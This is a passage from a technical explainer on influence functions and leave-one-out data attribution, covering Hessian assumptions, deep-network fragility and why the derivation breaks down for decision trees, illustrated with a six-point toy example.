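The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ drops out, but only if training really reached a minimum. Solving for $\Delta$ and keeping only terms proportional to $\varepsilon$ then gives

$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla L_i(\hat\theta)$$

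This step requires an invertible Hessian. Koh and Liang make the stronger assumption that $H$ is positive definite, so the risk curves upwards in every direction away from $\hat\theta$. They get this by assuming that the risk is strictly convex, which also rules out a second minimum.

With $\varepsilon = -1/n$, the estimated effect of deleting example $i$ on the parameters is $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L_i(\hat\theta)$. The chain rule turns it into an effect on the loss for the target case T:

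$$L_T(\hat\theta_{-i}) - L_T(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L_T(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L_i(\hat\theta)$$

The left-hand side is the LOO score, so a positive value again marks a proponent.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how changing the parameters would affect the loss on the other training examples. If moving the parameters in some direction would barely raise that loss, $H$ is small in that direction and its inverse is large. When Koh and Liang left out this factor for a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful and every other image appeared harmful, though many images with the same label were actually harmful.

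The convexity assumption requires the empirical risk to be convex in the parameters, but predictions can vary in any way with the input features. In one experiment, Koh and Liang froze all but the top layer of an image network. Its predictions remained a highly non-linear function of the pixels, but training the top layer was logistic regression, whose risk is convex in the parameters. A loss that is convex in the model's output does not guarantee a convex risk. Squared error is convex in the prediction, but when every layer of a neural network is trained, the prediction depends on the parameters in such a complicated way that the risk has many separate minima.

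### The mean of the six targets

The simplest model for the six-point example ignores both features and predicts a single number $\theta$ for every case. Take half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(y - \theta)^2$, as the loss. The minimiser is the mean, 4.5. Each example's loss has second derivative 1, so $H = 1$. The gradient for P6 is $4.5 - 10 = -5.5$, and the estimated effect of deleting P6 is

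$$\tfrac{1}{6} \cdot 1 \cdot (-5.5) \approx -0.917$$

Without P6 the targets add up to 17 and their mean is 3.4, so the true change is −1.1.

The estimate is too small because the derivation dropped the term $\varepsilon\nabla^2 L_i$. Deleting P6 leaves five examples, but the formula still uses the curvature from all six. Restoring the term replaces $H = 1$ with $1 - \frac{1}{6} = \frac{5}{6}$ and gives $-0.917 \div \frac{5}{6} = -1.1$, which is exact because the loss is quadratic. For the mean of $n$ targets, the uncorrected formula gives $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, so with 1,000 examples the error would be 0.1%.

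The chain rule adds further error. Suppose again that T's true target is 5, and that its loss is the full squared error. The gradient at 4.5 is −1, so the estimated increase in loss is 0.917. The true increase is larger, $1.6^2 - 0.5^2 = 2.31$, because the loss gets steeper as the prediction moves away from 5. Because the loss increases, P6 is a proponent for this model, although it was an opponent for the one-split tree.

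### When the curvature vanishes

Absolute error, $|y - \theta|$, shows why convexity alone is not enough. The average absolute error is convex, and a median minimises it. For the six targets, every value from 3 to 4 is a median. Suppose the software returns the midpoint, 3.5. The risk is flat there, so its second derivative is zero, and the formula would have to divide by zero.

Any reduction in P6's weight, however small, makes 3 the only minimiser, and any increase makes 4 the only minimiser. No derivative can describe this jump, because removing 1% of P6's weight has the same effect as deleting it, a change of −0.5.

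Without P6, the median of the five remaining targets is 3, and small changes to any weight leave it there. The derivative with respect to every weight is then zero, although larger changes would still move the median. (A decision tree's choice of split behaves similarly, staying the same and then jumping.)

Damping, a common remedy, adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. The formula then returns an answer, but for the median that answer depends entirely on $\lambda$. The gradient for P6 at 3.5 is −1, so the estimated effect of deleting it is $-1/(6\lambda)$. The estimate is −16.7 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and happens to equal the true effect of −0.5 for $\lambda = 1/3$. Damping works better where most directions already have curvature well above $\lambda$.

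### Avoiding the full Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. The largest logistic regression that Koh and Liang tested had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has more than 61 million entries, and inverting a matrix takes time proportional to the cube of its width. They avoid both forming and inverting it. For each prediction, they first compute the vector

$$s_T = H^{-1}\nabla L_T(\hat\theta)$$

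and then take its dot product with the gradient of every training example. The expensive step therefore happens once per prediction, however many training examples there are.

To find $s_T$ they need only products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which costs about as much as a gradient. One option is conjugate gradients, an iterative solver for linear equations. Another uses the matrix version of the geometric series,

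$$H^{-1} = I + (I - H) + (I - H)^2 + \dots$$

after scaling the loss so that the series converges. At each step the algorithm estimates $H$ from one randomly chosen training example. With ten runs of 5,000 steps, Koh and Liang got accurate estimates without even looking at all 55,000 examples.

### Koh and Liang's tests

Koh and Liang compared the formula with retraining in settings that satisfied fewer and fewer of its assumptions. For logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, they took one misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They deleted each of the 500 in turn and retrained the model without it. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, as expected from the derivation.

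They next tested a small convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, with 2,616 parameters. It had not converged after 500,000 training steps, and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they used damping with $\lambda = 0.01$. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86. However, they continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch. This favours a formula that describes small movements around those parameters.

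The formula greatly overestimated influence for a linear support vector machine, whose loss has no useful second derivative. This classifier uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - s)$, where $s$ is positive for correct classifications and grows with the model's confidence. The loss falls in a straight line until $s = 1$ and is zero from there on. Its second derivative is therefore zero on both sides of the kink at $s = 1$, however close an example is to the kink.

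Koh and Liang repaired this by calculating influence with a smooth approximation,

$$t\log\!\big(1 + e^{(1-s)/t}\big)$$

which approaches the hinge loss as $t$ goes to zero. They kept the parameters that they had trained with the original loss. With $t = 0.001$ the correlation with actual retraining was 0.95, and with $t = 0.1$ it was 0.91. This worked because the smooth loss closely resembles the original and the parameters can still move continuously.

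Koh and Liang also used influence functions to trace a model's errors to its training data. They worked on a hospital readmission problem with 20,000 diabetic patients, where the training data included 24 children, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so three of the remaining four had been. A logistic regression trained on this data misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to find from the coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated influence for one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential examples. The child who had not been readmitted helped the prediction, and the other three harmed it.

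The formula can also guide an attack on the training data. Koh and Liang used the network with a frozen lower part and looked for imperceptible changes to training images that would flip the prediction for a particular test image. Changing one training image was enough for 335 of 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they retrained the model after each change and saw the prediction flip. However, the trainable part of this model satisfies the convexity assumption.

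### Fragility in deep networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested influence functions on networks trained on datasets ranging from Iris, a table of flower measurements, to ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs. The estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Their quality also depended on the penalty on large weights, how the inverse Hessian was approximated, and even which test example was chosen. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the cause still unclear and re-examined these experiments, starting with conditions in which the convexity assumption holds.

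The influence function formula does not need a convex risk. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) call the belief that it does a "prevalent misconception". They argue that if the risk has several minima and training has reached one of them, the formula describes how that minimum moves. The minimum only has to be a strict local one, meaning that every nearby point has a higher risk.

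As worded, this condition is slightly too weak, although their formal argument also requires an invertible Hessian. The risk $\theta^4$ has a strict minimum at zero and is even strictly convex, but its second derivative at zero is zero. Adding $\varepsilon\theta$ moves the minimum to $-(\varepsilon/4)^{1/3}$, which changes infinitely fast at $\varepsilon = 0$. The formula needs a local minimum with positive curvature in every direction, so strict convexity is neither necessary nor sufficient.

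Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, had already proved that an invertible Hessian can replace convexity. The formula then approximates a minimum of the reweighted risk near the original minimum, but they pointed out that without convexity nothing guarantees that retraining will reach it. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, describe how a small change in the data can make training "basin hop" to a different minimum, which derivatives at the old one cannot predict.

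Without convexity, the formula still correctly describes one minimum, but leave-one-out (LOO) retraining may find a different one. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, still list strict convexity among the assumptions, and this condition makes the formula and LOO retraining agree.

Deep networks often fail the weaker condition too. In their ResNet experiments, Schioppa and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures the curvature in the most downward-curving direction, was about −5. Adding a damping term as small as the usual weight penalty, about 0.0001, could not make the matrix positive definite.

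Many researchers therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is derived by treating the network's outputs as linear in its parameters near $\hat\theta$. The only curvature left is that of the loss with respect to the outputs, which is never negative for squared error and other common losses. Adding a little damping then makes the matrix invertible, but it also changes what the formula estimates.

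### Five gaps between the formula and retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each departure from the assumptions matters. They started with leave-one-out retraining from the network's original random starting point and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence function as computed in practice.

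| Source of disagreement | What changes at this step |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained parameters instead of the original starting point |
| Proximity gap | A penalty, equivalent to damping, keeps the parameters close to their old values |
| Non-convergence gap | The other examples' losses give way to a penalty for changing the model's predictions |
| Linearisation error | A first-order approximation replaces the actual solution |
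| Solver error | An iterative method solves the linear equations only approximately |

The mean of the six targets illustrates the non-convergence gap. Suppose that training stops early, at $\theta = 4$. Deleting P6 and training to convergence gives 3.4, a change of −0.6. But further training on all six examples would have raised $\theta$ by 0.5, so the deletion accounts for −1.1. The influence function, calculated at 4, gives −1.0, which is close to the effect of the deletion but far from the −0.6 difference between the two models. Koh and Liang noted that near a minimum the effect of unfinished training is approximately the same for every deleted example, so it need not change the ranking.

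Across neural networks of several types, Bae and colleagues found that the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the disagreement. Linearisation and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller. The influence function was therefore a good approximation to the result of the first three steps, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If training stopped at parameters $\theta^s$, with predictions $f(x_j; \theta^s)$, the PBRF for half the squared error minimises

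$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x_j;\theta) - f(x_j;\theta^s)\big)^2 - \frac{1}{n}L_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

In other words, it raises the loss on example $i$ while keeping the parameters and all the predictions close to what they were.

The next table gives the correlation between influence estimates and three measures of the change in test loss, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

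| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 came from a different test, which may be why these results look incompatible with it. They used a very small network and deleted the 100 training examples with the largest estimated influence. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples, most of which probably had little effect on any one prediction, so differences between training runs could easily hide that effect. Bae and colleagues' rank correlations with the PBRF also vary more than the table suggests, falling to 0.52 for LeNet.

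Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining, and they propose the PBRF as the standard for judging them. This standard is reasonable for finding mislabelled examples, because an example that strongly affects the trained model is worth checking regardless of what retraining without it would do. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model would have predicted if a certain person's record had never been collected, because that depends on a model trained without the record, and the PBRF is designed to stay close to the model trained with it.

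Schioppa and colleagues proved a bound on how far two training runs can drift apart when their losses differ slightly, and found in experiments that the bound was sharp. Even with all randomness fixed, the formula predicted the changes for only a limited number of further training steps. They recommend using the formula within that range, for instance to correct a wrong prediction by taking a few training steps on the examples that most influenced it.

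More accurate computation improves influence estimates more than the small solver errors in the 2022 study might suggest. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) started from EK-FAC, a method that approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix separately for each layer, and refined its answer with a few hundred steps of an iterative solver. They retrained networks on many random subsets of the data and compared the results with the predicted ranking. The rank correlation was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. For a convolutional network, the averaged scores had a correlation of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

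Removing a large random subset has a bigger effect than removing one example, so the effect is easier to distinguish from training noise. This may be why accurate computation made a clear difference in this study. The study also found that low-curvature directions, which crude solvers effectively damp out, were essential for good estimates.

### Flat directions at a minimum

Large networks usually have whole families of equally good parameters, so their minima are not strict. A small change to the constant model shows that this need not matter. Write its prediction as $a + b$, with two parameters instead of one. Every pair that adds up to 4.5 minimises the risk. The Hessian

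$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has no inverse, because raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount changes nothing.

The pseudoinverse $H^+$ inverts a matrix only in the directions where it has curvature and leaves the flat ones alone. Here it is $\frac{1}{4}H$. The gradient for P6 is $(-5.5, -5.5)$, so the estimated effect of deleting it is

$$\tfrac{1}{6}H^{+}\begin{pmatrix} -5.5 \\ -5.5 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} -0.458 \\ -0.458 \end{pmatrix}$$

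The prediction therefore changes by −0.917, as it did with one parameter.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues extend this to networks by comparing the formula with unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through every step of training to find how the final parameters respond to an example's weight. Under certain conditions, the unrolled derivative converges to the influence function computed with a pseudoinverse, plus an unpredictable part along the flat directions. In their experiments, that part hardly affected the outputs. TracIn, a simpler method related to unrolled differentiation, adds up products of gradients from checkpoints saved during training.

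One condition is that the example's gradient has no component along a flat direction. The median of the six targets violates this condition because the risk is flat at 3.5 while P6 has a gradient of −1. The pseudoinverse of zero is zero, so the formula would predict no change, but deleting P6 moves the median by −0.5.

Schioppa and colleagues' finding that influence fades seems to conflict with this convergence result, which assumes that the learning rate shrinks over time and that training settles quickly into a minimum. How well the formula works for a given network therefore depends on whether its training settles. The result also concerns the derivative, and even a correct derivative can poorly predict the effect of deleting a whole example.

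### Training as a random process

Chance affects a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose treating a trained model as a draw from a distribution and asking how that distribution changes when an example is removed from the training data. They call this distributional training data attribution. Removing an example may shift the average prediction, change how much predictions vary between runs, or alter the distribution in some other way.

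The examples that most affect the average prediction can differ from those that most affect its variance across training runs. In a regression with one input feature, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. The researchers also removed random groups of examples from the training data of a network trained on data about concrete, then ranked the groups by their effect on the average and, separately, on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their groups.

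This view may also explain the poor results with LOO retraining, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe as "just noisy". Deleting one example from a large dataset changes the distribution so little that a few runs cannot reveal the change. When they deleted single examples from the concrete data, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero in individual runs but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of runs per deletion.

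Those predictions came from unrolled differentiation, so they support the influence function only indirectly, because it closely matches the unrolled derivative late in training. But they suggest that some of the earlier failures came from comparing the influence function with too few retrained models.

### Covariance in place of the Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse Hessian altogether. Instead of a single set of parameters, they consider a probability distribution over parameters, in which those with a lower total training loss are more likely. If $\phi(\theta)$ is any output of the model, the derivative of its average with respect to the weight of example $i$ is

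$$-\operatorname{Cov}\big(L_i(\theta),\, \phi(\theta)\big)$$

An example has a large influence if, as the parameters vary, its loss and the output tend to move together or in opposite directions.

For the mean of the six targets, let the probability of $\theta$ be proportional to $e^{-\sum_j L_j(\theta)}$, which gives a normal distribution with mean 4.5 and variance 1/6. The covariance between P6's loss and $\theta$ is $-5.5/6$, so the estimated effect of deleting P6 is −0.917, the same as before. Kreer and colleagues prove that the two methods agree to leading order whenever the classical formula is valid.

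The covariance also exists where the classical formula fails. With absolute error, the estimated change in the average $\theta$ from deleting P6, using the same calculation, is −0.58, and the actual change is −0.54. The flat stretch between 3 and 4 is not a problem because the distribution covers all of it and extends beyond both ends.

A network has too many parameters for an exact calculation, so Kreer and colleagues use sampling. They add a term that keeps the distribution close to the trained parameters, then sample from this distribution by taking noisy training steps. At each sample, they record the losses on the training and test examples, and they compute the covariances from these losses. To leading order, the added term has the same effect as damping.

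On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the method predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC but took around five times as long. It did worse than EK-FAC on fine-tuning a small language model with 14 million parameters. For the largest language models in the study, it was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC, though retraining those models to check the scores would have taken too much computation. This speedup applies to a small number of queries, since EK-FAC requires a lot of initial computation that many queries can share.

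Sampling is the main weakness of the Bayesian method. Noisy training steps may not explore the distribution properly, and there is no established way to choose how widely the distribution should spread around the trained parameters. This choice affects the influence scores, so two analysts could get different scores from the same model. The method needs no second derivatives, but each sampling step follows the gradient of the loss, so the loss must change smoothly with the model's parameters.

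## Why the derivation fails for a decision tree

A fitted tree responds smoothly to changes in some of its parameters but not in others. *Soft Gradient Boosting with Learnable Feature Transforms for Sequential Regression* (2025) writes a tree as a sum over its leaves:

$$f(x) = \sum_{l} \gamma_l\,\mathbf{1}(x \in P_l)$$

Here $\gamma_l$ is the value of leaf $l$, $P_l$ is the region of inputs that reach it, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}(x \in P_l)$ equals 1 inside that region and 0 outside. A small change in a leaf value changes the prediction slightly. If the border of a region shifts slightly, most predictions stay the same, but any input that ends up on the other side gets the value of a different leaf.

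### Smooth losses and non-parametric models

The loss function is not the obstacle, since boosting itself relies on the derivatives of a smooth loss. Let $g_j$ and $h_j$ be the first and second derivatives of example $j$'s loss with respect to the current prediction for it. In one of the two common formulas that Sharchilev and colleagues give, the value of a leaf is

$$-\frac{\sum_j g_j}{\sum_j h_j}$$

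with both sums over the examples in the leaf. For half the squared error, this is the mean residual. A support vector machine has the opposite problem: its parameters move continuously but its loss has a kink, which is why smoothing the hinge loss was enough to repair the estimates.

Being non-parametric is not the obstacle either. The effect of deleting an example from a nearest-neighbour model is easy to work out. Predictions can change only for inputs that had the example among their $k$ nearest neighbours, and for them the next nearest example takes its place. It follows that, with $m$ training examples, there is at most a $k/m$ probability that deleting one changes whether the model classifies a random new case correctly. Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev (2019) repeat this known result in *Stability of Decision Trees and Logistic Regression*. Kernel regression, which averages all the targets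 but counts those of nearer examples more heavily, is also non-parametric, and its predictions vary smoothly with the weight of each example.

In both models, the analyst can fix the distance measure before looking at any targets. A tree uses the targets to decide which examples count as neighbours, so deleting one example can change the neighbours of inputs that have little to do with it.

### Choosing a split by comparison

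Give each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 after deletion. For each possible tree structure $S$, let $R_S(w)$ be the smallest weighted squared error that a tree with that structure can reach. For the one-split tree, $S$ is either "split on A" or "split on B", and training selects

$$\hat S(w) = \arg\min_S R_S(w)$$

A larger greedy tree repeats this comparison at every node. Each $R_S(w)$ varies smoothly with the weights, but $\hat S(w)$ comes from a finite list, so it stays the same until another candidate overtakes it and then changes abruptly. The fitted structure is therefore piecewise constant in the weights, while the leaf values vary smoothly as long as the structure is fixed.

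The derivation of the influence function starts from the condition that the gradient of the risk is zero. This condition determines the leaf values, but the risk has no gradient with respect to the choice between A and B. Numerical thresholds don't solve the problem, because moving a threshold within the gap between two neighbouring data values sends no training example to a different leaf. The risk is therefore flat there, and its gradient is zero at good and bad thresholds alike.

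Unless two candidate splits tie exactly, a small enough change in the training examples' weights does not change the tree's structure. The derivative of the prediction then exists and correctly describes the effect of very small weight changes. The error comes from extrapolating that derivative to the deletion of a whole example.

### What happens when P3 is missing

In the six-point example, the one-split tree splits on A and predicts 22/3 for T. P3 has A = 0, so it is not in T's leaf, and a small change in its weight does not affect T's prediction. But suppose its weight falls to zero.

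| Weight of P3 | Squared error, split on A | Squared error, split on B | Prediction for T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.33 | 34.00 | 22/3 |
| 0.5 | 22.27 | 24.40 | 22/3 |
| 0.4 | 22.00 | 22.00 | tie |
| 0.3 | 21.71 | 19.39 | 2 |
| 0 | 20.67 | 10.00 | 2 |

P3 has a low target, 3, but shares B = 1 with the two points that have the highest targets, 8 and 10. This is the main reason B looks like a poor split. As P3's weight falls, the error from splitting on B falls much faster than the error from splitting on A, and below a weight of 0.4 the tree splits on B. T then shares a leaf with P1, P2 and P4, whose mean target is 2.

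P3 is not in T's leaf under either split. The derivative of T's prediction with respect to P3's weight is therefore zero at every weight except 0.4, where it does not exist. Higher derivatives are zero too, so a higher-order Taylor expansion would not capture the effect.

The next table compares the true effect of each deletion with the estimate from the derivative at full weight. For an example in T's leaf, the estimate is $-(y_i - \tfrac{22}{3})/3$.

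| Deleted example | Split after refitting | Prediction for T | True change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | A | 22/3 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | A | 22/3 | 0 | 0 |
| P3 | B | 2 | −16/3 | 0 |
| P4 | A | 9 | +5/3 | +10/9 |
| P5 | A | 7 | −1/3 | −2/9 |
| P6 | A | 6 | −4/3 | −8/9 |

For P4, P5 and P6, the estimate is two-thirds of the true change, as is usual for a mean of three targets. The curvature correction would make these three estimates exact, but it would leave the estimate at zero for P3, which has by far the largest effect.

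Computing the influence function does not reveal the problem here. If the two leaf values are the only parameters, the risk is strictly convex and its Hessian is diagonal and positive definite, so every assumption of the derivation holds. The formula is correct for a tree that must keep splitting on A.

Deleting P3 also shifts the feature attribution from A to B. With all six examples, the baseline is 4.5, A scores +17/6 and B scores 0. Without P3, the baseline is 4.8, A scores 0 and B scores −14/5. Each set of scores correctly describes its own tree. In *Boosted decision trees*, Coadou (2022) calls the underlying problem variable masking. A feature that is slightly worse than another may never appear in the tree, so it seems irrelevant even though it would matter a great deal if the other were unavailable.

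The effect is milder in the two-tree booster, which uses both features. Without P3, its first tree splits on B and its second on A, and the prediction for T falls from 4.90 to 4.20. The structure still changes when P3's weight reaches 0.4, because the first tree makes the same comparison as the one-split tree.

Brophy and colleagues found such changes in boosted trees trained on Adult, a standard census dataset. They counted how often, across the ensemble, each training example landed in the same leaf as a given test case. Deleting only the example with the largest LOO effect changed the distribution of these counts, so the trees' structure had changed. On average, deleting the top two examples in the LOO ranking affected the test loss less than deleting just the first.

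In the six-point example, two deletions can have less effect than one. Deleting P3 alone lowers the prediction for T by 16/3, and deleting P1 alone doesn't change it. Deleting both lowers it by only 13/3, because T's new leaf then lacks P1, whose target of 0 would have lowered the leaf's mean. If P3 and P4 are both deleted, the splits on A and B divide the remaining four points identically, so they have the same error. The prediction for T is then 9 or 1, depending on how the software breaks the tie.

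The example also exposes a gap in a theoretical argument that trees are stable. Arsov and colleagues treat the examples in a leaf as neighbours and apply the nearest-neighbour bound to trees. For a classification tree with $v$ leaves, they get a bound of $1/v$ and conclude that deeper trees are more stable. Their proof assumes that deleting an example can affect only the inputs in that example's own leaf. This holds if the tree's structure stays fixed, but deleting P3 changes the prediction for every combination of A and B.

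### Near-ties and instability

Statisticians have long known that decision trees are unstable. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) explains that this commonly happens when many different models predict almost equally well. A slight change in the data can then replace the best model with one that has similar accuracy but a very different structure. Coadou notes that, given enough data, the different trees will perform equally well. The change may therefore matter little to someone who only wants predictions that are accurate on average, but a lot to someone who wants to explain a single prediction.

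Greedy training makes this worse, since a new split at the root changes the examples available to every split below it, but it is not the underlying cause. *Optimal Survival Trees* (Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) describes an alternative that revisits the splits of a whole tree, keeps any change that improves the overall objective, and repeats the process from many random starting trees. According to Bertsimas and Digalakis, trees optimised as a whole are more stable than greedy ones but still unstable. Even in the one-split tree, where the greedy choice is also the best possible one, the split flips when P3 is deleted.

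Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, define stability directly in terms of leave-one-out retraining. A deterministic algorithm is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-stable if, for every training set and every input $x$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big\{|f(x) - f_{-i}(x)| > \varepsilon\big\} \le \delta$$

In other words, at most a share $\delta$ of the possible deletions may move the prediction by more than $\varepsilon$. For T and the one-split tree, one deletion in six moves the prediction by more than 2. In a simulation with 500 examples and 40 features, Soloff and colleagues found that a regression tree with a maximum depth of 50 was highly unstable, which also makes it hard to believe that deeper trees are more stable.

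A smooth model can be unstable too. In the same study, logistic regression with 200 features and almost no penalty on large parameters was highly unstable with 500 examples but quite stable with 1,000. But its parameters move continuously as an example loses weight, so a large effect can show up in the derivative, whereas for P3 the derivative is exactly zero.

*Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) divides the variation in a tree's predictions into "leaf regret", the variation within a leaf when the structure is fixed, and "structural regret", the variation due to changes in the structure. Structural regret vanishes if the structure stabilizes as the sample grows.

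One way to reduce this instability is to prefer stable trees during training. Bertsimas and Digalakis measure the distance between two trees by matching their paths from root to leaf and comparing the feature ranges and predicted classes of the matched paths. They use this distance to select the most stable trees from a collection. In six medical applications, stability improved by 38% on average, with a 4.6% loss of predictive power. Another remedy is bagging, which averages many trees grown on resampled data. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1994) identified the instability of the underlying method as the vital element in bagging's success.

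### How slowly split points settle

*Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) measures the stability of a split at two levels, first the feature the tree splits on and then the threshold it uses. Deleting P3 changes the feature. With numerical features, the threshold can also change while the feature stays the same. For the simplest case, statisticians have worked out how quickly the estimated threshold converges as the amount of data grows.

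That case is a one-split tree fitted to a smooth curve with a single numerical feature. Its parameters are the split point $d$ and the two leaf values. Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Analyzing Bagging*, showed that the error of the estimated split point shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, while the error of an ordinary mean shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data for a split point and four times as much for a mean.

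A rough calculation explains the cube root. Suppose the split lies a distance $t$ from its best position $d^0$. The expected total squared error is then higher by an amount proportional to $nt^2$. The number of examples that change leaves is proportional to $nt$, and their noise adds a random amount of order $\sqrt{nt}$ to the difference in error between the two splits. The two amounts are of the same order when $t$ is of order $n^{-1/3}$, so within that distance noise largely determines which split is chosen. In a smooth model, the random part is of order $t\sqrt{n}$ instead, and the same calculation gives $n^{-1/2}$.

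Banerjee and McKeague (2007), in *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees*, derived the joint behaviour of all three parameters. Their motivation came partly from the Everglades, where ecologists interpret a split point as the phosphorus concentration at which pollution starts to upset the ecosystem. For large $n$, the scaled error of the split point behaves as

$$n^{1/3}(\hat d - d^0) \to \arg\max_t\,\big[a W(t) - b t^2\big]$$

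where $W$ is a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, running in both directions from zero, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on the data's distribution. The result is not a normal distribution. It is another maximum over competing positions, so even with very large samples the split point still depends on a search.

Bühlmann and Yu had assumed that the leaf values converge faster than the split point, at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate, but Banerjee and McKeague showed that they also converge at the cube-root rate. In the limit, the errors in the leaf values are fixed multiples of the split point's error, so most of the uncertainty about a leaf value comes from uncertainty about which examples belong in the leaf. A calculation that holds the tree's structure fixed omits this uncertainty.

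These results require a smooth curve with one best split point. If the curve has a jump, the split point converges much faster, at a rate close to $n$. If two split points are equally good, the chosen split point may never converge. Banerjee and McKeague give the example of the curve $x^2$ with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, where the best split points are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$. The prediction at $x = 0.9$ is about 0.74 or 0.26, depending on which split fits the sample better. This change in prediction corresponds to the switch between A and B.

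The ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the training set with replacement, also fails for split points. Bühlmann and Yu say this is because the limit depends on smooth distributions, while a bootstrap sample comes from a discrete one. Subsampling, which draws much smaller samples without replacement, still works.

MARS, a method that fits connected line segments, searches the data for the points where segments meet, much as a tree searches for its thresholds. But its prediction has only a kink at each such point, and Bühlmann and Yu show that the estimated point converges at the usual rate, with a normal limit. The search alone therefore does not explain the slow convergence in trees, and the jump in a tree's prediction also matters. Every split in a tree adds a band of inputs, with a width of order $n^{-1/3}$, where predictions are unstable, so Bühlmann and Yu conclude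 that large trees are less stable than small ones.

### Soft trees

If the jump is the problem, an obvious repair is to remove it. A soft decision tree sends each input down both branches, in proportions that vary smoothly. *Distributed Decision Trees* (2014) defines the output of node $m$, unless it is a leaf, as

$$y_m(x) = g_m(x)\,y_{\text{left}}(x) + \big(1 - g_m(x)\big)\,y_{\text{right}}(x), \qquad g_m(x) = \sigma(w_m^\top x)$$

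where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The vector $w_m$ has a weight for every feature, so the choice between A and B becomes a matter of degree.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) assumes that training consists of a fixed sequence of differentiable updates and that small changes in the example weights produce controlled changes in the output. A soft tree of fixed size, trained by gradient descent, can satisfy both assumptions, but a greedy search cannot. Some soft trees also fail to satisfy them, because their training algorithm adds nodes one at a time until it meets a stopping rule, and whether to stop is a discrete choice. A soft tree's risk, like a neural network's, is generally not convex, so retraining may end at a different minimum.

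Soft trees also predict differently. As *Variational Boosted Soft Trees* (2023) explains, computing a prediction requires evaluating every leaf, and the boundaries need not be parallel to the feature axes. With only one gate, a soft tree can fit the six points as well as any function of A and B. Let its two leaves have the values 0 and 19, and let the odds of the second leaf be

$$\tfrac{1}{18}\cdot 4.8^{A}\cdot 3.375^{B}$$

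For T, the odds are 4 to 15, so the soft tree predicts $19 \cdot \tfrac{4}{19} = 4$. For the other combinations of A and B, it also predicts the mean target of the matching training examples.

The ordinary one-split tree predicted 22/3 for T. Without P3, the soft tree still fits all the remaining means exactly and still predicts 4 for T, so P3 has no influence on that prediction. The influence function also gives zero, which is now correct. But smoothing fixed the estimate by changing P3's true effect from −16/3 to zero, so the estimate gives no information about the original tree.

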